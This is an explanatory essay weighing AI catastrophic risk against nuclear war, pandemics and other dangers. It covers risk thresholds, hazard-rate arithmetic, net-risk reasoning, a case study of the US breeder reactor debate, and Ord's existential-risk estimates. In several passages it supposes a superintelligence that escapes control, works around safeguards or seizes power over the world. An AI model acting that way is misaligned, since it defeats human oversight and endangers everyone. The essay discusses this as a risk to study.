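# Weighing AI risk against other catastrophic risks and against AI's power to reduce them

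## Kinds of risk, and how their size and timing are measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. It might also help prevent other catastrophes and cure diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year. Researchers compare AI risk with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics partly to decide what deserves money and attention, and partly to decide whether and when anyone should build more powerful AI.

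In a simplified case, a society can choose whether to build a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. The superintelligence might escape control and kill everyone, or it might make pandemics easy to stop and wars easier to avoid. If the society doesn't build it, nuclear war remains possible, viruses keep crossing from animals to people, and everyone now alive will still die eventually. Neither option is safe, so the society has to compare dangers that differ in size and timing.

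### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity. The threshold is a matter of convention, and conventions differ by a factor of two hundred or more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes events with several million deaths. An older, widely used threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a Cambridge review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, describes two higher thresholds, the deaths of 10% and of 25% of the world's population. Proponents of the 25% threshold chose it to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through. With about eight billion people alive, 25% is two billion deaths.

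Few events in history pass the higher thresholds. Covid-19 killed between 7 million and perhaps 20 million people, according to Sundaram and Mani, so it may not pass even the 10-million threshold. The 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million, or 5.4% of humanity. The Black Death may have passed 10%. Sundaram and Mani say it killed more than half the world's population, but that looks too high. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with the Oxford philosopher, puts the toll at 25–50% of Europeans. Europe then held roughly a fifth of humanity, so European deaths alone would be 5–10% of the world's population, and whether the total passed 10% depends on deaths elsewhere.

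Forecasts of AI disaster depend heavily on how much harm counts as a disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and their median answer was 62%. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 in which more than 10% of people die within five years, their median was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

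MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The forecasting panel gave a chance of 1% or less to a catastrophe on the 10%-of-humanity scale by 2030. The two groups may disagree enormously, but more plausibly the word "catastrophic" covers much smaller events in the survey.

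Extinction risk is narrower. It is the chance that no humans remain, or too few for the species to continue. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that some forecasting studies draw the line at a population below 5,000. The report was written for the US Department of Homeland Security after Congress passed a law in 2022 that required an assessment of such dangers. Congress used "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. Most academic writers use the term more broadly, for the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this broader usage in 2002. It includes outcomes with many survivors, such as Ord's example of a totalitarian regime that locks in its rule over the entire world.

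The difference between these definitions matters for AI risk. Suppose an AI system permanently seized control of the world but left most people alive. This would be an existential catastrophe under the broad definition, because humanity would have lost its future, but it might not register at all on a measure that counts deaths.

The broad definition also has problems. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the notion is not completely clear, and examines whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). These two definitions can classify the same event differently. An event might make a good future very unlikely but still possible, so that expected value falls sharply even though the potential, strictly speaking, remains.

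### Why recovery matters

A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would leave about seven billion survivors, roughly as many people as were alive in the early 2010s. They might rebuild, which would be impossible after an event that killed everyone.

Extinction would kill about eight times as many people as a catastrophe that killed a billion. On the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, it would therefore be roughly eight times as bad. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, whose lives extinction would prevent. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that, under certain assumptions, there could be 80 trillion of them. With numbers like that, the difference between a billion deaths and eight billion is small compared with the loss of everyone who might have come later.

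The line between recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes is blurred, however. Willis and colleagues point out that a collapse of civilization could lead to extinction, because the survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid or to manage the nuclear materials and pathogens they inherited. They add that recovery is poorly understood. So the war that kills a billion people also carries some existential risk, and nobody can say with confidence how much.

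### Magnitude and timescale

A risk's magnitude includes its reach as well as deaths and recoverability. In a 2002 scheme, Bostrom separated the scope of a harm from its intensity. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer as a harm that affects everyone but that humanity can endure, and the genocide of a single people as local but terminal for its victims. Willis and colleagues also count damage to government and to the quality of life, which a death toll leaves out.

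Timescale covers how fast a harm unfolds as well as when it arrives. An asteroid impact causes its damage at once. AI could also do damage slowly, as companies and governments build it into power grids, finance and other systems on which people depend, and Willis and colleagues treat such slow harm as catastrophic too. Many definitions, however, require a sudden event. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both reach the 10-million bar every year, yet neither appears on lists of catastrophic risks, because neither is a new event. This omission matters little when comparing nuclear war with asteroids, but it is serious when weighing AI's dangers against its possible medical benefits, because it excludes most of the benefits from the comparison.

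The basic measure for dangers that recur or persist is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a given bad event happens if it has not happened yet. Geologists often express it as a return period. Willis and colleagues put the yearly probability of a volcanic supereruption at 0.0067%, or about one in 15,000 years.

To turn a yearly figure into a cumulative one, start with survival. If the hazard rate is r, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − r)^n. The chance that the event happens at some point in those n years is therefore

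1 − (1 − r)^n

If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Adding the annual risks gives 10%, which is close enough. At 1% a year, adding gives 100%, but the correct figure is about 63%.

| Hazard rate per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
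| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The formula is correct only if the hazard rate stays the same from year to year. For nuclear war it does not, because the danger rises and falls with the decisions of a few leaders. When the rate varies, the risk over the whole period is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of survival.

Ord applies this reasoning in reverse to estimate natural risks, including undiscovered ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or around two in a billion. The true natural risk is therefore probably far lower, and Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's figure as under one in 2,000 per century. This argument can't show that the risk from nuclear weapons or AI is low, because humanity has no such track record with either.

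### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come from moving into a new condition. Step risks are now often called transition risks, Ord's term.

Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that, without any means of deflection, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Natural pandemics are also state risks, and so is nuclear war, because some danger persists for as long as the arsenals do. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. The spread of the necessary tools is a transition, but once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the risk recurs every year until defences catch up.

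Superintelligence is usually the leading example of a transition risk, and Ord's estimate of it takes a typical form. In 2020 he gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and an 80% chance that humanity would come through the transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives a 10% risk for the century. The risk is concentrated around the transition, so it would be a mistake to treat it as 0.1% a year. A society avoids the risk if it never builds superintelligence, and no longer faces it after coming through the transition safely.

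In the forecasting panel's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. By the formula above, the hazard rate is about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.1% a year afterwards. The risk is front-loaded, though less sharply than a pure transition risk would be. One reason for the less sharp decline may be that part of AI risk is a state risk. For example, a terrorist could misuse a capable model in any year when one is available.

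The EA Forum article goes further, arguing that most existential risk comes from transitions because human activity causes most of the risk and man-made risks tend to be transition risks. The second premise is shaky because nuclear weapons are a man-made risk but not a transition risk. The conclusion still holds on Ord's estimates, but only because AI accounts for 10 of the roughly 17 percentage points of total risk.

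A state risk gives a reason to hurry out of the dangerous condition. A transition risk does not by itself give a reason to hurry, and delay helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer. If AI would reduce state risks but bring a transition risk of its own, the state risks favor speed while the transition risk can favor delay. Economists and philosophers have built models to find the best date for the transition.

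### Net risk, and the choice between two risky futures

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it serves both beneficial and destructive ends. Chin gives the example of a model with advanced biological capabilities, which can assist medical research or help someone make a weapon. A decision therefore needs to account for both the harm AI might do and its effect on background risk, the risk humanity faces from everything other than the technology being assessed.

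Net risk combines them. It is total risk with the technology minus total risk without it, and it can be negative. In an invented example, a society without superintelligence faces a 10% chance of destruction over the next century. With superintelligence, it faces a 4% chance of destruction at the outset, but if all goes well the other dangers shrink to 3%. Its chance of survival is then 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93%, so total risk is about 7%. Net risk is about minus 3 percentage points, which means building superintelligence makes the society safer. If the initial danger is 10% instead of 4%, total risk is nearly 13% and net risk is about plus 3 points. The break-even risk, at which building is no worse than not building, is an initial danger between 4% and 10%.

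Forecasts seldom provide the numbers needed for this calculation. In the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, against 10% for one related to AI. The 5-point difference doesn't measure the background risk in a world without very powerful AI, because both figures are for a world that already has it, and it may have made war or pandemics more or less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters also doubted that the causes can be separated, because they expect AI to play a part in nearly every path to catastrophe.

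The choice is therefore "between different risky trajectories", as Bostrom (2026) puts it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rather than between AI and safety. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people a day will continue to die from disease, ageing and other causes, while other new technologies add to the danger for everyone. Critics have likened developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart patient's decision about whether to have a dangerous operation, since refusing surgery is also risky.

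The general point is sound, and it applies to opponents of AI development as much as to supporters. The analogy is more open to dispute. Everyone now alive has a fatal condition, so the analogy fits the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts in that paper. Whether humanity as a whole has a fatal condition depends on how large the background risk is. If that risk is small, humanity is more like a fairly healthy patient who can wait for a better surgeon.

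People who accept all of this still reach four different conclusions. Some hold that AI is the largest existential risk and should come first. Others think its benefits justify accepting a large risk. A third group thinks advanced AI should wait until protections exist, and a fourth considers the comparisons unreliable. They disagree about how large the risks are, whether AI removes more danger than it adds, when to build it, what the benefits are worth and to whom, and how to split money among the risks.

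## Breeder reactors: how an earlier dual-use technology was weighed

In the 1970s Americans argued over whether to build breeder reactors, nuclear reactors that make more fuel than they consume. Supporters expected breeders to supply electricity for centuries. But the fuel was plutonium, which can also be used to make nuclear bombs. The choice resembled the one about AI in that the benefits looked large, the possible harm was enormous but hard to estimate, and waiting was an option. Enough time has passed that we can compare the forecasts made then with what happened.

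### How a breeder makes fuel and bomb material

Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, forms of an element that differ in mass. Only 0.72% is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning that even a slow neutron can split its nucleus. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons can't split. A splitting nucleus gives off heat and, on average, somewhat more than two neutrons. According to *The Plutonium Breeder*, Cochran's critical survey from about 1991, one of these neutrons has to split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction running, and the rest escape or end up inside other atoms.

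Uranium-238 absorbs many of the neutrons released by fission. Over a few days, a nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, which is fissile. So every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some new fuel as it runs. The conversion ratio is the number of fissile atoms produced for each one consumed. In a light-water reactor, the ordinary commercial type, it is about 0.5 to 0.7.

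A breeder pushes the ratio above 1 by keeping its neutrons fast. Plutonium-239 gives off about three neutrons for each fast neutron it absorbs, compared with 2.07 when uranium-235 absorbs a slow one. One of the three keeps the reaction going and one replaces the plutonium atom just used up, which leaves nearly one to make up for lost neutrons and breed extra plutonium. Water would slow the neutrons, so most designs cool the core with liquid sodium. A blanket of uranium-238 around the core catches neutrons that leak out.

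The effect on the energy supply follows from a short sum. Suppose a light-water reactor with a ratio of 0.6 consumes 100 fissile atoms. It leaves 60 new ones. If engineers recover and burn those, they get 36 more, then about 22, and so on:

100 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250

Even with perfect recycling, the reactor gets energy from only 2.5 times 0.72% of the uranium, or 1.8%. With a ratio of 1 or more, the series never converges, and the fuel lasts until the uranium-238 is gone, which yields over fifty times as much energy. Most light-water reactors use their fuel only once and don't reach 1.8%, so the real advantage is larger. Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's atomic energy department, puts it at 80 to 100 times in Khaleej Times' *India hits nuclear breakthrough with successful test of prototype fast breeder reactor* (2026).

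The same property makes plutonium-239 both a fuel and an explosive, and a piece about the size of a softball is enough for a bomb. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them without the enrichment plants that a uranium bomb requires. The less plutonium-240 builds up alongside the plutonium-239, the better the material is for weapons. According to Cochran, weapon-grade plutonium is usually defined as having less than 7% plutonium-240. The plutonium in spent fuel from a light-water reactor has about 25%, which makes a bomb harder to design but not impossible. Plutonium from a breeder's blanket has had much less exposure to neutrons, so it tends to be weapon-grade.

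Light-water reactors make plutonium too, around 260 kilograms a year each. But if nobody reprocesses the spent fuel, the plutonium stays inside rods too radioactive for a thief to handle. A breeder programme has to extract the plutonium to use it as fuel. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb, and a country with many breeders would ship plutonium between reactors and factories by the ton.

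### The benefits and costs as people saw them

Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, predicted in 1945 that the first country to develop a breeder would have "a great competitive advantage in atomic energy". By the early 1970s, American electricity demand was doubling about every nine years, and the known reserves of cheap uranium looked small. In 1971 President Nixon called the breeder the nation's best hope for clean, economical energy. The breeder received about half of the federal energy research budget in fiscal year 1974, according to Resources, a magazine of the economics institute Resources for the Future.

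The physicist Alvin Weinberg, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, made a longer-range case for breeders. At a meeting in Tennessee in December 1976, he argued that light-water reactors were a passing phase, because about 3.5 million tons of usable uranium would yield only some 25,000 gigawatt-years of electricity (Ohanian 1977, *Condensed Workshop Proceedings*). A gigawatt-year is the output of one large reactor running for a year. World energy use, he said, might grow five- to tenfold within a century. He considered solar power without a backup uncertain on that scale and thought fusion might never work. He also raised a worry that was then new, the "rather spooky question of a carbon dioxide catastrophe". This was an early appeal to the value of low-carbon power, though few people gave it much weight at the time.

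The most serious risk was proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. A government could buy breeders and reprocessing plants for electricity, accumulate plutonium legally, and turn it into weapons at short notice. Terrorists might also steal plutonium. Critics feared that guarding against theft would require a federal security force with powers that threatened civil liberties.

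Accidents were a less speculative danger, since two American breeders had already had them. In 1955 the fuel rods in a small experimental reactor, EBR-I, bowed inward as they heated up. This packed the core more tightly, which raised the power and heated the rods further. The centre of the core melted. In 1966 a blockage in the sodium flow melted fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Cochran notes that until then experts had not considered such an accident credible.

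The last consideration was cost. The official price of Clinch River, a planned demonstration breeder in Tennessee, rose from $700 million in 1973 to over $1.7 billion two years later. *Resources* put the plant's cost at more than $3,000 per kilowatt of capacity, about five times that of a light-water reactor. Defenders of breeders blamed the high cost on the design of that one plant.

### The cost-benefit analysis of 1974

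The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of the breeder, analysed its own programme three times and each time concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs. The second analysis was the *Updated (1970) Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1972), and the third appeared in a 1974 environmental impact statement.

For the 1974 version it calculated what the country would pay for electricity up to 2020 with breeders and without them. The difference was the gross benefit, and subtracting the cost of research gave the net benefit. Four assumptions did most of the work:

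- Electricity demand would reach 27.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2020, over fifteen times the level of the mid-1970s.
- The United States had about 4 million tons of uranium in conventional deposits, so the price would climb as reactors used up the cheap ore.
- Breeders would cost $100 per kilowatt more than light-water reactors when they entered the market in 1987, but the gap would close by 2000 as builders gained experience. The Commission assumed no such learning for light-water reactors.
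- Future money counted for 10% less with each year of delay, the discount rate that the White House budget office preferred.

The discount rate worked against the breeder because the research costs came early and the fuel savings came late. Discounting reduced the $8.4 billion research bill only to $4.7 billion, but a dollar saved in 2020 counted as 1/1.1^46 dollars in 1974, or about 1.2 cents. At that rate the programme could pay for itself only if the savings were very large, so the forecasts of demand and uranium supply mattered a great deal.

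The Environmental Protection Agency found the draft inadequate, largely because of flaws in this analysis. Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, attacked the revised version in 1975 with two colleagues. The Commission had run its model under many combinations of assumptions, and the three chose the combination they found most realistic: half the demand, about 6 million tons of uranium, and a price gap that never closed. The table gives the result in billions of 1974 dollars, followed by runs that change one assumption at a time.

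| Assumptions | Gross benefit | Research cost | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' choice | 0.4 | 4.7 | 0.08 |
| Same, but with the Commission's full demand forecast | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Same, but with the price gap closing by 2000 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Same, but with scarcer uranium | 6.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 |

On the critics' assumptions, the public would get back 8 cents for each dollar spent. With demand raised to the Commission's full forecast, the programme only broke even. It showed a clear gain only with a uranium supply that the Commission itself had labelled pessimistic. Even the critics' figure of 6 million tons of uranium may have been low, because the electricity industry's own research institute estimated about 13 million. In the introduction to its statement, the Commission accepted lower demand and a later start for breeders, and those two changes alone cut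 the net benefit to about zero.

Outside economists also had doubts. Bupp and Derian (1974), in *Breeder reactor in the U.S.*, concluded that breeders would compete only if they cost at most $50 per kilowatt more than light-water reactors and uranium rose above $50 a pound. They thought both conditions questionable.

None of these figures includes proliferation, theft or accidents. The critics took those dangers seriously, but they could reject the programme on cost alone, without estimating the chance that a stolen bomb would destroy a city. EPRI's *Analyzing the Reprocessing Decision* (1978), a Stanford study for the industry's research institute, later tried to estimate those dangers in dollars and favoured allowing reprocessing. Its result was only as reliable as its guesses about how often reprocessing leads to a new nuclear-armed state, and there are very few historical cases on which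 to base them.

The defenders' best reply was that the breeder was insurance. Weinberg was thinking about the next century and beyond, and at a 10% discount rate a benefit a hundred years away keeps less than a hundredth of 1% of its value. Someone who cares about people in 2076 could reasonably reject such discounting. Weinberg also didn't dismiss the dangers. In *To breed, or not to breed*, an article reviewing the debate, he proposed five conditions for going ahead: confining radioactive work to a small land area, restructuring the industry, imposing heavy security, training a professional cadre, and making the responsible institutions effectively immortal. The last condition is a lot to ask of any institution, and it shows how much protection even a leading advocate thought the technology would need.

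### Manne and Richels and the value of waiting

By 1978 some people had begun to doubt that cost-benefit analysis could settle the debate over breeder reactors. In *A decision analysis of the U.S. breeder reactor program*, Manne and Richels (1978) attributed its failure to do so partly to weaknesses in the earlier studies. They recast the problem as a decision tree, with strategies ranging from speeding up the programme to abandoning it.

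In a decision tree, the government chooses a strategy, learns something, such as how much uranium there is, and then chooses again. The analyst gives each possible discovery a probability and works backwards from the last choice to the first. This allows the analyst to include the value of being able to change course, which is left out when an analyst uses a single forecast to judge whether the programme pays.

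An invented example shows how this changes the answer. Suppose a breeder programme costs $5 billion and there is a 20% chance that uranium turns out to be scarce. Breeders save $15 billion if it is scarce and $1 billion if it isn't. The government can instead spend $0.5 billion on ten years of modest research to find out whether uranium is scarce, and build only if it is. Because of the delay, the breeders would then save only $12 billion.

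| Strategy | Uranium scarce (20%) | Uranium plentiful (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +10 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Research, then decide | +6.5 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building the breeder now loses money on average, but abandoning it is also a mistake. Waiting is best if the chance of scarcity is between about 7% and 50%. If the chance is higher, it is better to build at once, and if it is lower, to give up. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and the idea also appears in models of when to build superintelligence.

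Waiting has this value only if the delay brings useful information and doesn't give up too much. In *Waiting for the Breeder*, Manne (1974) had already studied a related problem, namely which power stations to build in the 1980s if breeders would arrive at an unknown later date. In his model, running out of uranium ore did not lead to disaster in the twenty-first century, which suggests that a late breeder would be bad but tolerable.

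Cochran and his colleagues proposed a similar course in 1975: cancel Clinch River, keep a small research programme, and reconsider in ten years. They also feared that building breeders would make it impossible to stop later. A large programme creates companies, agencies and jobs that depend on it, and takes money from alternatives that might have replaced it.

### What the United States decided

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Opponents of the breeder saw this as proof that civil nuclear aid could lead to a bomb, though it also proved that a country didn't need a breeder to build one.

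In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and postponed the commercial breeder. He also tried to cancel Clinch River, but Congress kept funding it, and President Reagan later revived the licensing process. The project ended in 1983, when environmentalists and fiscal conservatives together persuaded Congress to stop the funding. By Cochran's account, the country had spent about $16 billion on breeders over three decades. The proliferation argument probably would not have been enough by itself to end the project, since Congress had kept funding Clinch River under a president who accepted that argument.

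### How the forecasts turned out

American power stations generated about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2020, roughly a seventh of what the Commission had forecast. The critics' figure was half the Commission's, but still more than three times the actual output.

Uranium didn't become scarce either. Bupp and Derian's figure of $50 a pound was in 1974 dollars, and when the spot price spiked to about $136 in 2007, that was only about $32 in 1974 dollars. Uranium stayed plentiful partly because the United States built far fewer reactors than planners had expected. CONAES, a National Academies study of nuclear and alternative energy, calculated that 2.4 million tons of uranium oxide would supply about 400 gigawatts of light-water reactors for their whole lives. American nuclear capacity levelled off at around 100 gigawatts. At that capacity, Weinberg's 25,000 gigawatt-years would last over 250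 years.

The cost of breeders, by contrast, rose. A test reactor in Washington state was budgeted at $87 million, but its cost had reached $933 million by 1975. Britain concluded in 1988 that it could not justify a commercial breeder, and Cochran's survey found the technology uneconomical everywhere. Cochran was a long-standing opponent of breeders, but governments that had spent heavily on them reached a similar conclusion.

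The critics' predictions about energy were poor too. They thought that solar, geothermal and fusion power could supply about a third of the 27.6 trillion kilowatt-hours that the Commission forecast for 2020. Solar supplied about 3% of a far smaller total, geothermal supplied less than 1%, and fusion supplied none. The critics were right about the breeder mainly because demand was so low that nobody needed its replacements on that schedule.

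Deferring breeder reactors therefore turned out to do little harm. The country went on burning coal, which produced smoke and carbon dioxide, but a utility that wanted nuclear power could buy a light-water reactor and plenty of uranium to run it. A breeder would have replaced the same coal at a higher price.

The deferral's effect on safety is harder to judge. France, Japan and the Soviet Union continued to develop breeders anyway. No country appears to have made its first bomb from a breeder's plutonium, but few breeders have been built.

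### Breeders and plutonium fuel in 2025 and 2026

Russia is the only country that runs large breeders commercially. According to Sharma's *India's fast breeder reactor attains criticality*, these are the BN-600 and BN-800, and China has made progress with its own fast reactor, the CFR-600.

India's 500-megawatt prototype breeder at Kalpakkam achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Construction had begun in 2004, according to The Telegraph India's *India takes second leap towards energy security as Kalpakkam reactor achieves criticality*. Deccan Herald's *Kalpakkam Reactor* reports that the reactor missed its 2010 starting date and that its cost rose 2.5-fold. The government has still approved two more. India has limited uranium but a great deal of thorium, which breeders can help turn into fuel, so the breeder offers India more than it offers a country that can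 buy uranium cheaply. Nuclear power still supplies only 3.1% of Indian electricity.

The United States has returned to plutonium, this time using tons of it left over from Cold War weapons. In October 2025 the Department of Energy invited companies to apply for up to 19 tonnes, enough for more than 2,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025) names Oklo as a likely recipient. Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed the reactor company and once chaired it.

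In May 2026 the department chose Oklo and four other firms for advanced negotiations. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, explains that the plan is attractive because advanced reactors are short of suitable fuel while AI is pushing up demand for electricity. The Department of Energy (2026) presents the plan as a way to turn a multi-billion-dollar waste liability into an asset.

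The objections resemble those made in 1977. Three Democratic members of Congress wrote that the transfer would raise the risk of proliferation, and that America could hardly discourage civil plutonium use abroad while using it at home. Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that no American reactor is designed for such fuel. An earlier attempt to build a plutonium-fuel plant ended in 2018, when the expected cost neared $48 billion, a figure the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg gives in *САЩ ще дават плутоний от ядрени оръжия за гориво на нови АЕЦ*. The Biden administration had planned to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico.

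This plan would consume existing plutonium instead of breeding more, so its net risk could be lower than a breeder's. If the fuel ended up in reactors, it would no longer be available for weapons. The danger is in handling the plutonium before then and in the precedent the plan would set. As of December 2026, the government was also pursuing new sites for the nuclear industry. *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reports that the three states had begun drafting agreements to host "nuclear lifecycle" campuses.

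### What carries over to AI

The breeder's expected benefits did not materialize. The Commission's engineers understood the physics, but they were wrong about how much electricity people would want and what the competing reactor would cost to run. Estimates of AI's benefits, which people often treat as more certain than its risks, could be wrong for similar reasons. A claim that AI will cure diseases or prevent wars has to be compared with what people could achieve by other means, including narrower AI.

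The case also shows why counting only one country's gains and losses can mislead. American customers would have saved money on electricity, but the victims of a bomb made from diverted plutonium might have lived anywhere, and the price of electricity would not have reflected their losses. Similarly, AI companies and their customers could benefit from a system that harms people who never used it.

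Plutonium is easier to control than an AI model, however, because it is a physical substance that inspectors can weigh and guards can lock up. Even so, keeping track of it is difficult on an industrial scale. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. But stealing plutonium at least reduces the stock, whereas a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, then make more copies with almost no effort.

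Civil and military nuclear work are also partly separable. Light-water reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so a country can generate nuclear electricity without separating plutonium. Civil and military uses may be harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model, because the same knowledge of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons.

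The breeder reactor EBR-I melted because heat bent its fuel rods, a fault engineers could study and design out. Unlike a reactor, a superintelligence might pursue its own aims and work around safeguards, so people's record of containing reactors is weak evidence about whether they could contain a superintelligence.

These differences make AI look more dangerous than the breeder, but delaying AI also looks more harmful than delaying the breeder. Americans still had electricity without breeders because light-water reactors and coal plants supplied it. An AI that could cure ageing may have no comparable substitute, and people who die waiting for it can't benefit from it later.

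## The view that AI is the largest existential risk and should come first

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* makes the best-known case for this view. Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and his estimate for AI was much higher than the others. People who rank AI first do so mainly because natural disasters, war and disease would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a superintelligence that took control might not. They also argue that the danger is close and that too few people work on it.

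### Ord's estimates and what has changed since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord repeated the main figures and described how each risk had changed. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* includes the smaller figures. "Unaligned AI" means AI whose goals differ from what people want.

| Cause | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Change by 2024, according to Ord |
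|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other man-made risks, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | – |

Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger gives about an 82% chance of getting through the century. The total risk is therefore about 18%, close to Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6.

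Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be about 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics 1% to 10%, so even by Ord's account pandemics might be the largest risk. MichaelA suspects the true uncertainty is wider still. MichaelA also points out that Ord never says exactly what the AI figure covers. It clearly includes an AI that seizes power, but perhaps not people who use an obedient AI to do terrible things.

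In the 2024 talk Ord declined to give new numbers, because none of the risks had changed much compared with the rounding in his estimates. Climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The narrower estimate mattered because most of the existential risk had been in the extreme cases. The likely range had gone from 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of something worse, to 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C.

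Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. Ord had rated the existential risk from nuclear war low partly because nobody knew of a way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

For pandemics, Ord weighed the fast development of Covid vaccines and better air filtration and genetic sequencing against low biodefence spending and language models that might help people make pathogens.

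Ord's account of AI has aged more than the rest. In 2019 the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which had learned a great deal about human moral judgement, were not designed as agents, and might level off near human ability because they were trained on human writing. Ord weighed these hopeful signs, and new government interest, against a worsening race between large companies. Since then developers have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks alone. A plateau at human level also looks unlikely, since AI has solved one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics, as CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* mentions. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord still put the total risk at about one in six.

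### Why other dangers rank lower

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival record to estimate upper limits on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably below that too. Applying the same 10% standard to the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

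Over a century, these limits are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Even the most cautious limit, 1 in 140, is far below Ord's figure for AI.

One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so the record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that humans had to develop some ability, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If extinction rates were high, the few lineages that developed the ability would mostly have done so quickly, so their histories would be shorter than the one humans have. In the model where this ability arises in a single chance step, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if the ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

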